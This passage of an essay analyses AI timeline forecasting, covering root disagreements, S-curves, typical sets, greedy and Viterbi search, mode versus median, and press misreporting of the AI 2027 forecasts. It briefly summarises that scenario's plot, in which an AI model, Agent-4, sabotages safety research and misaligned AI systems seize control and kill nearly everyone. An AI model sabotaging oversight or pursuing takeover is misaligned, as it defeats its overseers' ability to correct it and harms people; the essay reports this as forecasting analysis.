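The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the *root* disagreements, those that didn't follow from another disagreement. For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. For jobs, they compared 2,358 pairs and found contradictions in only 37%, so both conclusions could have been right in the other 63%.

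| Root disagreement about | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Facts made up nearly 39% of the premises in the existential-risk arguments but only 19% of the root disagreements, which is what one would expect if people share evidence but differ over what it implies.

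One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

These percentages describe the guests of one podcast, and the same arguments appear in many pairs. The low share for definitions is also weak evidence about timelines, where forecasters often use one name for different events. When the models label a root disagreement as a forecast, the label doesn't explain the disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether new jobs will replace old ones must still have some reason for their different expectations, such as a different reference class.

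### Whether the dispute is really about history

Fisher and Severini think that it is. They argue that people who debate whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, and much less about AI itself. In their view, every position depends on answers to some questions that science can't settle:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it?
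- How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady rate or stagnate?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about technological growth, even though Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis thinks the same growth is the middle of an S-curve and will level off.

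The data didn't settle the argument because a logistic S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential. When it has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. Kurzweil said that he and Modis simply disagreed about how long the levelling-off would take. Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. In 2005, Modis fitted one to internet use and estimated that it would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

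Fisher and Severini are right about this sort of argument, in which people fit one curve to centuries of history, but they are less convincing about current AI forecasts. Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on quantities that companies could measure. Erdil has also moved towards earlier dates, which would be odd if his view depended only on his philosophy of history.

The question about biology also matters less than they suggest. If machines do most of the work in the economy, they will transform it whether or not philosophers consider them intelligent.

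Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who expects AGI soon has to defend a series of claims, including that technology will keep growing exponentially. But growth only has to last until AI reaches the relevant level, and for a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance, each claim only has to be plausible. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that people who call AGI inevitable have much more to prove. In terms of Bayes' rule, those people have a prior of 100% and people who think machine intelligence is impossible have a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence can change either group's mind.

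### Selection, incentives and herding

Each side can also explain the other's forecasts without discussing the evidence at all. Usually there is something to the explanation.

People who answer surveys about AGI probably find the subject more important than people who don't answer. Fisher and Severini point to the survey by Müller and Bostrom, which had a response rate of 31%. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the people running the survey had organised. Survey averages also leave out the doubts of some academics who refuse to make long-range AI forecasts because they consider them too unscientific.

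Some forecasters have commercial incentives. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies with the most aggressive forecasts are often the ones investing the most. An investor who takes the spending as confirmation of the forecasts may be counting the same opinion twice. The companies might also spend that much even if they don't believe the forecasts, because they can't risk letting a competitor get there first. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses some executives of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors.

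Forecasts can affect when transformative AI arrives. Predicting an early date attracts money and researchers, which may make it arrive sooner, and predicting a distant date may have the opposite effect.

Herding is harder to see. Suppose five forecasters read the same METR report and all move towards fast progress. Ben hears from each of them and treats their opinions as five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, so he raises his probability from 5% to 98%. If they were all reacting to one report, he should have raised it to only 17%. He was reasonable to listen to them, but he needed to ask what each one knew that the others didn't.

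None of these biases shows which date is right. Suppose the head of an AI company announces that AGI is close. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance of such an announcement if progress is fast, and a 60% chance even if it is slow, because it helps the company raise money. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises Ben's probability of fast progress from 5% to about 7%. The executive's incentives are a reason for Ben to raise his estimate only slightly, but not a reason to lower it. To lower it, he would need to think that executives make such announcements more often when progress is slow.

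Correcting for bias also requires knowing how large it is. Here the biases run in both directions, and nobody has measured them well. Looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the biased source is usually more useful. For instance, METR's own assessment of Anthropic's progress is better evidence than the polls of the company's employees.

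## Why the most likely scenario can still be unlikely

Suppose Ann and Ben came to agree on the probability of every step on the way to transformative AI. They could then write the scenario in which each step goes the way they both expect. Even if that scenario were more likely than any other they could write, they should still expect it to be wrong.

### Ten steps that will each probably go as expected

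Take a scenario with ten steps, each of which has an 80% chance of going as expected, whatever happens in the others. One step might be that a company automates coding by a certain month, and another that the government leaves it alone. The *joint probability* of several events is the probability that all of them happen. For independent events it is the product of their separate probabilities, so the chance that all ten steps go as expected is

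0.8^10 = 0.107.

If ten steps each have an 80% chance of going as expected, the path on which they all do is at least four times as likely as any other, but it still has an 89% chance of not happening. A path on which only the fourth step goes differently has a probability of 0.8^9 × 0.2, or 0.027, and each further departure divides the probability by four again.

| Steps that go differently | Number of such paths | Probability of each path | Probability of all of them together |
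|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.67% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.17% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.04% | 8.8% |
| 5 or more | 638 | 0.01% or less | 3.3% |

Two departures are nearly three times as likely as none. Each path with two departures is only a sixteenth as likely as the all-expected path, but there are 45 of them.

A scenario's lead over its rivals is a poor guide to its own probability. If each step can go wrong in four equally likely ways instead of one, the best rival's probability falls to 0.8^9 × 0.05, or 0.7%. The path where every step goes as expected is then 16 times as likely as any other, but its probability is still 10.7%.

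For a better than even chance that all ten steps go as expected, each step would need a probability of more than 93%. For an 80% chance, each would need about 98%. Few people would claim that much certainty about even one step.

The outcome of a scenario can be likely even if the scenario as a whole is not. If transformative AI arrives whenever at least seven of the ten steps go as expected, it has an 88% chance of arriving, even though the chance that all ten do is only 11%. In one ending of AI 2027, for example, AI systems with their own goals kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland says on AXRP that the weapon is just one specific mechanism, and that he considers the outcome overdetermined once such systems run everything. Thinking the weapon is far-fetched is therefore not by itself a reason to doubt that nearly everyone would die.

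### Too probable to be typical

The gap between the most probable path and what usually happens grows with the number of steps. A tutorial from the statistical software project Stan uses 100 steps, again with an 80% chance of success at each. An unbroken run of 100 successes is about a trillion times as likely as any particular sequence with 80 successes and 20 failures. But so many different sequences have 80 successes and 20 failures that a run of 100 successes essentially never happens. In a million simulated attempts, the highest number of successes was 96, and 99% of the attempts had between 69 and 90.

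Information theory has a name for the sequences that do happen, the *typical set*. Its definition uses *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a step is. For a step with an 80% chance of going as expected, the entropy is

H = 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits.

The typical set consists of the sequences whose probability is close to 2^(−nH), where n is the number of steps. If n is large enough, almost any sequence that occurs will belong to this set. With ten steps, 2^(−7.2) is 0.0067, exactly the probability of a path with two departures. The all-expected path is 16 times as probable as that, which is too probable for it to belong to the typical set.

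In *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his textbook, MacKay (2003) makes the same point with strings of 100 digits, each of which is 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. The most probable string is all zeros, but MacKay printed fifteen strings drawn at random and, judging by their probabilities, each contained at least seven 1s. He also warns that typical strings are not all about equally probable. Although they contain roughly similar numbers of 1s, the most probable of his fifteen was about 400 million times as probable as the least.

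The theory is about long sequences, and ten steps is not very long. If each step independently has an 80% chance of going as expected, all ten will do so about one time in nine. But a scenario as detailed as AI 2027 makes far more than ten claims, and even twenty independent claims at 80% each would all come true only about 1% of the time.

### The surprise that never comes in any particular month

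Lifland gives an example of how this affects scenario writers. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extremely unusual happens. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event. If the months are independent, the chance of n months without one is 0.97^n.

| Length of the story | No unusual event | Exactly one | Two or more |
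|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| 60 months | 16% | 30% | 54% |

Leaving the event out of a two-year story is reasonable, because the most likely number of events is still zero. Over five years it is a poor choice, because there is an 84% chance of at least one. Yet a five-year story with no events is 32 times as likely as a story with a single event in a particular month, such as March of the third year. An author who writes the most likely five-year story will therefore include fewer unusual events than is realistic.

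On AXRP, Lifland calls the month-by-month method "a bit degenerate". He says the AI 2027 team tried to include enough strange events but probably fell short, and that perhaps they should have sampled more. An author could do this by rolling dice for each month and including an unusual event on certain rolls. But, as Lifland recognises, critics can then correctly say that whichever event came up almost certainly won't happen.

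In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also finds the published scenario unrealistically smooth, since the real world has wars, terrorist attacks and sudden changes of policy. He acknowledges that adding a few such events would make the scenario more realistically strange, but also less realistic because those particular events are unlikely.

Earlier forecasters sometimes dealt with this by stating what kind of scenario they were presenting. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, began a set of ten alternative projections for 1975 to 2000 with a "surprise-free" one, in which politics, the economy and culture mostly carried on as usual. It advised readers not to treat this outline as a prediction, and included a section in it on possible surprises and turning points. This seems like the right way to use a scenario in which everything goes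 as expected, because it gives planners a baseline for describing departures without requiring anyone to believe that none will happen.

### Picking the likeliest next step

The AI 2027 website, by contrast, calls its scenario a "best guess" in a summary that a forum user named Manuel reposted. There are at least three ways to make a best guess about a sequence of events, and they can produce three different stories from the same beliefs.

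Here is an invented set of beliefs about how the American government will treat AI companies:

| By the end of 2027 | During 2028 | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| The government steps in (60%) | Licensing law | 20% |
| The government steps in | State-run AI project | 20% |
| The government steps in | Treaty with China | 20% |
| The government stays out (40%) | Unregulated race between companies | 36% |
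| The government stays out | Voluntary pause | 4% |

An author who writes a scenario forward from the present first asks whether the government will step in. There is a 60% chance that it will, so the author assumes it does and then picks one of three equally likely continuations. The finished scenario has a probability of 20%.

But the most probable sequence, at 36%, is that the government stays out and the companies race. The author missed it by choosing the more likely first step without checking what came after. Intervention is 60% likely, but that probability is split among the several forms it can take. If the government stays out, which is 40% likely, the companies race nine times in ten.

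Computer scientists call choosing the most likely option at each step *greedy search*, and they have studied it because programs that write text one word at a time run into the same problem. The *Beam Search* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a four-step example. Greedy search produces a sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.048. Taking the second most likely option at the second step gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.054, because the slightly less likely choice makes the next step more predictable. The difference here is small, and greedy search often does reasonably well, but it isn't guaranteed to. In the government story, it lost nearly half of the available probability in two steps.

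#### The exact method

Checking every path would solve the problem, but the number of paths grows too quickly. In the textbook's example, a ten-word sentence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^40 possibilities. If the probabilities have a suitable structure, the *Viterbi algorithm* finds the most probable sequence with far less work. Engineers use it, for example, to recover messages from noisy signals.

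The algorithm goes through the steps in order. For each state the world could be in at a given step, it keeps only the most probable path to that state. This is safe as long as the future depends only on the present state and not on how the world got there. Two paths that reach the same state then have the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities, so the less probable path can never become the more probable one. After the last step, the algorithm picks the most probable path that remains. With ten steps and three possible states at each, there are 59,049 paths, but the algorithm examines only 81 ways of extending an earlier path.

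Scenario authors can rarely use this method. It requires a list of possible states and a probability for every transition between them, and in world politics those probabilities depend on past events as well as the current state. A government that has just caught another country stealing AI models will react differently to the next incident from one that hasn't. An author could include that history in the description of each state, but the number of states would soon become unmanageable.

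*Beam search*, which the textbook chapter recommends for writing text, is more practical. It keeps the few most likely unfinished paths at each step instead of only one. An author who kept both openings of the government story would have found the 36% path. Beam search can still miss the most likely path, because that path may start with steps so unlikely that the author drops it early.

#### A story made of likely moments

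The remaining way to make a best guess is to pick the most likely state for each date separately. In the invented example, the most likely state at the end of 2027 is that the government has stepped in (60%), and the most likely state during 2028 is an unregulated race (36%). But the combined story, in which the government steps in and an unregulated race follows, has a probability of zero.

Statisticians call an estimate *pointwise* if it treats each moment separately. *Estimation of Viterbi path in Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2018) notes that a pointwise path can contain an impossible transition and so have zero probability. People still use such paths because they contain the fewest errors on average. The expected number of true statements is 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 out of two in the impossible story, but only 0.76 in the most probable sequence. Someone who graded the two stories line by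 line would therefore tend to give the impossible one a higher mark.

This could easily happen to a scenario written by a team. If one person forecasts what AI can do in 2028, another forecasts the politics and a third the economy, each may choose the most likely outcome in their own field. Those outcomes may be incompatible, so someone has to check them against each other.

Even the sequence that really is most probable can be a bad summary of what a forecaster believes. *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation* (2023) warns that the Viterbi path (the most probable sequence) may perform poorly when several competing paths have similar probabilities. AI forecasts are usually in that situation, because almost any detailed story about the next five years has many rivals that are nearly as likely.

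### The winner depends on the categories

In the government example, the forecaster thought the government would probably step in, yet it stayed out in the most probable sequence. The same can happen with forecasts of how fast AI will progress.

Imagine a forecaster who gives slow AI progress a 70% chance and fast progress a 30% chance. Many things might slow AI down, such as an electricity shortage, a financial crash or a technical obstacle, so the forecaster has written ten slow scenarios with a probability of 7% each. The two fast scenarios have a probability of 15% each.

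The most likely of the twelve scenarios is therefore a fast one, and it is more than twice as likely as any slow one. But slow progress overall is more than twice as likely as fast progress. A newspaper that reported the fast scenario as the forecaster's most likely would be accurate, but it would mislead its readers about what the forecaster expects.

The result can also change while the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. If the forecaster splits each fast scenario into three equally likely versions, according to which company gets there first, each version has a probability of 5%. Every slow scenario is then more likely than every fast one. The modal year has the same weakness, as Ord's grouping of years into presidential terms showed.

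Comparing only scenarios with the same level of detail would be fairer, but the level of detail is hard to define. A shortage of electricity might count as one scenario or as five, depending on whether forecasters distinguish which regions run short and when. Quantities such as the amount of computing power a company owns don't even have natural categories to start from.

A better approach is to decide which question matters, add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that give each answer, and then pick a scenario to illustrate the likelier answer. This approach has a formal version for the sequence models that the Viterbi algorithm handles. *The posterior-Viterbi* explains that when several states share a label, adding up their probabilities before choosing a label can improve the result. Among the forecaster's twelve scenarios, the slow ones add up to 70% and the others to 30%, so the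 illustration should be a slow scenario.

Lifland says that for the most important matters, including whether the AI's goals would conflict with people's and how far the government would get involved, the AI 2027 team tried to choose what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. For example, the AI systems in the story come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalls that the team gave that possibility a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

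The order in which the team made these choices matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI's goals will match what its makers intended, and a 70% chance that they won't, divided among many unintended goals of at most 15% each. If all the possibilities were on one list, the intended goals would rank as the most likely. The team avoided that result by first choosing between the two general categories, intended and unintended.

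With this method, readers can't tell from the story which statements are the team's forecasts and which are there to make it concrete. If they take the AI's exact goals as a forecast, they will think the team was far more confident than it was. They may also dismiss the scenario because those goals are improbable, even though the team itself expected that detail to be wrong.

### What happens when the steps are connected

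The steps in the ten-step example were independent, but in the real world they aren't. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American company's AI model because that company is close to automating coding. The theft makes the race closer, which is one reason a committee of officials and company leaders finds it hard to slow down. If the early steps happen, the later ones become more likely, so multiplying ten separate 80% figures would give too low a probability.

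The objection is right about that calculation, but it applies only to some kinds of 80%. The general rule for a joint probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

and so on for further steps. If an author has already asked how likely each step is *given that all the earlier ones went as expected*, and the answer was 80% each time, the connections between the steps are already in the numbers. The joint probability is 0.107, however closely the steps are related. The objection matters when the 80% figures describe each step on its own.

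In that case, connections can raise the joint probability a lot. Suppose all ten steps rest on one assumption, for example that AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to the rest of AI research. The assumption has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, each step has a 95% chance of going as expected, and if it is false, only 20%. Each step on its own still has the same probability as before, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% is 80%. The chance that all ten go as expected is now

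0.8 × 0.95^10 + 0.2 × 0.2^10 = 0.479.

| | Independent steps | Steps with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All ten go as expected | 10.7% | 47.9% |
| At least seven go as expected | 87.9% | 79.9% |
| Five or more go differently | 3.3% | 19.9% |

When the steps share an assumption, the detailed story is more than four times as likely as when they are independent, and the most likely result is that every step goes as expected. This counters the claim that the most probable sequence must be untypical. But the chance that at least seven steps go as expected is lower, and the chance that half or more of the story is wrong is six times as high. A mistake about the shared assumption makes most of the steps wrong together, instead of just one.

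Connections between steps can only raise a scenario's probability so far. The whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step, so ten steps at 80% each have at most an 80% chance of all happening, however closely they are connected. Some connections also make a scenario less likely. For example, the theft of an AI model might alarm the government enough to impose a slowdown, which would make another expected step less likely.

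Multiplying probabilities can also mislead sceptics. Anyone can make an outcome look nearly impossible by splitting the route to it into twenty steps and giving each a probability of 80%, because the product is about 1%. That figure may be much too low if each probability ignores the earlier steps. Even if each probability correctly accounts for them, 1% is the probability of only one route. To conclude that the outcome is unlikely, the sceptic would also have to show that there are few other routes to it.

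A shared assumption makes the early steps of a scenario much more informative about the later ones. If the steps were independent and the first one failed, Ann and Ben would still give each of the other nine an 80% chance. With the shared assumption, that one failure should cut their confidence in the assumption from 80% to 20%, because a step is 16 times as likely to fail if the assumption is false. Each of the remaining nine steps would then have only a 35% chance of going as expected.

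## Most likely year and middle estimate: the case of AI 2027

When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, or close to it. This is a much weaker claim than most people read into the title. When the team's forecasts later changed, several newspapers misreported the size of the change.

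### The story and how the team wrote it

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, its AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. In January 2027, its model Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal the model. By March, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, Agent-3, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but overall algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because coding is only part of the research.

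Later that year, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the next model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work. In October, someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In the one that AI 2027 presents as more plausible, the company keeps racing, AI systems with their own goals gradually take control of everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of AI, and humans stay in control.

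Eli Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean joined later, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the story and started again. Writing forward can miss the most probable sequence of events, but starting again let the team change early steps once it knew where they led.

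*AI 2027* also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, games that simulate the development of AGI. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the games start in April 2027, the last point at which the team felt the story was anything like a robust prediction. After that, every game went differently. Most ended with superintelligence, but in some China invaded Taiwan, and a few led to a world war.

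AI 2027 acknowledges this uncertainty in the scenario itself. According to the scenario, AI's progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, could plausibly go five times slower or faster, and so take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### What the authors believed about dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, meaning AI at the level of top human experts. The last row of this table subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that they reported in April 2026.

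| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as work began | 2027 | 2038 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | About 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that good benchmark scores would still leave a lot of real work to automate.

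Lifland had been moving in the opposite direction. At publication, the two versions of the team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being flawed or leaving something out. He then added a year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI.

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 means he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Lifland must have given it an even lower chance. Yet all the forecasters who worked on the timelines considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder. These beliefs are consistent, because a forecaster's most likely year can come well before the median.

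### How far apart the mode and median can be

The *lognormal distribution* is a common way to describe a wait that can't be shorter than zero but might be very long. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and the waiting time itself has a long right tail. If m is the median wait and σ measures how uncertain the forecaster is, then

mode = m × e^(−σ²) and mean = m × e^(σ²/2).

If the median wait is 5 years and σ = 1, about two thirds of the probability lies between 1.8 and 13.6 years. The mode is then 1.8 years and the mean is 8.2. Only 16% of the probability lies before the mode. The year centred on the mode, from 1.3 to 2.3 years away, is more likely than any other year-long period, but a forecaster who names it still has about an 87% chance of being wrong.

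The mode comes early because the curve squeezes the short waits into a few years and spreads the long ones over decades. Half the probability lies beyond year 5, but no single year out there gets much of it. More uncertainty makes this stronger:

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival before the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 years | 5 years | 5.7 years | 31% |
| 1 | 1.8 years | 5 years | 8.2 years | 16% |
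| 1.5 | 0.5 years | 5 years | 15.4 years | 7% |

A forecaster who becomes less certain without changing the median should therefore name an *earlier* most likely date. A near date in this case is a sign of uncertainty, though people usually take it as a sign of confidence.

If Lifland's median was in the middle of 2031, it was about 6.2 years away when the team published. With σ = 1, the mode would be 2.3 years away, in the middle of 2027. His real distribution may have had a different shape, but the example shows that someone with a median of 2031 could sincerely publish a story set in 2027.

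At the launch, Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which presumably means faster than about 80% of the possibilities. In the example with σ = 1, the mode is earlier than 84% of the possibilities. So the same date can be both "our most likely year" and "faster than we expect", although few people who hear only the first description would guess the second.

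### Running a model with every setting at its median

The AI Futures Project also reports a date from a single run of its model, with each of the many uncertain settings at its median. This date is neither the mode nor the median of anyone's forecast. To get a median date from the model, the forecasters run it many times, drawing a random value for each setting every time, and take the middle result. The single run gives one clear trajectory, which is convenient for a website, but the AI Futures Project warns that the date from this run sometimes differs significantly from the median of the random runs.

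Suppose AGI needs both a new training method and a certain amount of computing power, and each independently has a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2030. In the run with median settings, both are ready in 2030, so AGI arrives that year. But the chance that both are ready by then is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

If two independent developments are both needed, the median date for having both is when each has a 71% chance of being ready, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If each wait follows a lognormal curve with a median of 5 years and σ = 1, that date is 8.6 years away. A single run that uses the median wait for each gives 5 years, which is 3.6 years too early.

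The error can also go the other way. If *either* the method or the computing power were enough, the chance by 2030 would be 75%, and the true median wait would be 2.9 years instead of 5. Correcting such a run requires knowing how the parts of the model fit together, so simply adding a few years to it doesn't work.

### How newspapers reported the change

The team released a new model at the end of December 2025, and news reports followed within days. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and put superintelligence in 2034. The article also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published AI 2027. A careful reader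 could have worked out from this that the comparison was wrong, but the headline and opening sentence described a delay.

Other reports were less accurate. *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Qubit, says AI will be able to develop itself in the early 2030s *at the earliest*, which turns a middle estimate into a lower limit. According to Inc magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends that month trying to align its superhuman coder, and humanity survives until 2030 even in the worse ending.

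Later that month, AI Futures Project published a correction that named The Guardian, The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and criticised The Washington Post. The authors had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Most of these outlets had compared the old modal year with the new model's run at median settings, and The Washington Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. The run on the model's website used Lifland's settings, but the outlets presented it as Kokotajlo's view.

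The mistaken comparison therefore used different statistics from different forecasters. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 at the time. The early 2030s date fits Lifland's median, which was early 2032.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since publication, and Lifland's about three and a half. That is a substantial change in nine months, so the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's most likely year may have moved much less. Toby Ord discussed a Kokotajlo distribution in spring 2026 that peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, the same median as Kokotajlo's January forecast. If that distribution is the January forecast, his most likely year had moved by only one year.

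The authors share the blame for the confusion. They acknowledged that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare median with median or mode with mode would have had to search for the numbers. They have since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, so the story of a delayed forecast was out of date. Lifland's median for an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved slightly less, to mid-2028. Both had estimated that AI's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.

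Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The April changes undid more than half of the delay since publication in Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, and somewhat less than half of the delay in Lifland's.

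### The argument over the title

Critics of the choice of 2027 point out that the two main forecasters had medians of 2028 and 2031, so a story set in 2029 or 2030 would have fallen between them. Most people who see a year in a title assume that the authors expect the event in that year, and few consider that it may be only the mode, the single most likely year. If 2027 then passes without AGI, the public may dismiss everything else the authors have warned about.

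If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that will be weaker evidence against the AI 2027 scenario than some critics expect. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), for example, calls the scenario "way off" and anticipates gloating at Christmas 2027. Suppose Kokotajlo had given AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic had given it 5%. The probability of no AGI by then would be 60% if Kokotajlo was right and 95% if the sceptic was, so its absence would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

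One of the team's explanations, which Lifland gives on AXRP, is that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and his median then moved to a later date. This explains why the draft used 2027, but it is a poor reason to keep that date. It also means that the team started with a median rather than by looking for the most likely year. When the median moved, the old date was still defensible as a mode.

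Another explanation for keeping the date is the work needed to change it. In the discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo says it was too late to rewrite the whole story to happen a year later, and at the launch Alexander admitted that the date would be "annoying to change". Lifland adds that the team could easily have adjusted the figures for computing power, but that moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the intelligence explosion half as fast, would have meant a lot of rewriting. Such changes would affect the theft, the leak and the committee's decision, which all depend on how far ahead OpenBrain is at the time.

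That is a fair defence of the plot but a much weaker one of the title, which the team could easily have changed. Kokotajlo has since said that one of the alternatives, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Others liked it less because most of the story is about how AI gets to superintelligence, and little of it is about superintelligence itself.

The AI 2027 team also replies that they stated their uncertainty. A footnote on the front page said that their medians were "somewhat longer" and that the scenario depicted "something like our mode", and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". So the accusation that they hid their real views is false. However, the footnote didn't give the medians, and "somewhat longer" understates Lifland's, which was four years after 2027. The team added a clearer note to the introduction only in November 2025,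 seven months after publication.

Writing two endings didn't help with this problem either. Lifland says a single ending might have made the team seem more confident than it was. But both endings share the same dates up to the committee's decision in late 2027, so they convey uncertainty about whether humanity survives, not about when AGI arrives.

Some defenders compare the scenario to a project plan. The steps of a project might add up to four months, but someone might promise it in six because something usually goes wrong. A story that follows the steps will likewise be faster than its author expects, but it is easier to criticise than one padded with invented delays, which is a good reason to write it. However, the four-month figure is a plan rather than a forecast, while the AI 2027 website described its story as the team's best guess and its goal as predictive accuracy.

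The best argument for an early date is that a warning can be worth giving even if the danger probably won't come that soon. If there is a 20% or 30% chance of AGI within three years, governments need to hear about it well before the median date. Putting 2027 in the title was an effective way to get their attention. But readers couldn't tell from the title what probability AI 2027 assigned to that year, which event the year referred to, or whether it was a mode, a median or a deadline. Changing the title to "AI 2028" would have matched Kokotajlo's median without clarifying any of these points.

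People could also give the title too much credit. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. If one arrives then, many people will remember AI 2027 as a confident prediction that came true, although its lead author thought at publication that AGI would probably take longer.

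## Why a detailed story seems more probable than it is

AI 2027 gives a detailed story as well as a date. Spies steal a model, an employee leaks a memo and a committee votes, and each event gives readers a reason to expect the next. Many people find a forecast easier to believe when it is told as a story, even though each added event is one more thing that could turn out differently.

Adding a detail multiplies a story's probability by the chance of that detail, given the rest of the story. That chance can't exceed 1, so the detail can't make the story more probable. This is the *conjunction rule*. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks that in a quarter of those cases Chinese spies steal a leading model first. The chance of both is then 5%. A detail that is almost certain given the rest of the story lowers the probability only slightly. Someone who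 thinks a story is more probable with a detail than without it commits the *conjunction fallacy*.

### An invasion of Poland

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule on more than 3,000 people in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them, although it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

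Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982, 115 people took part at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

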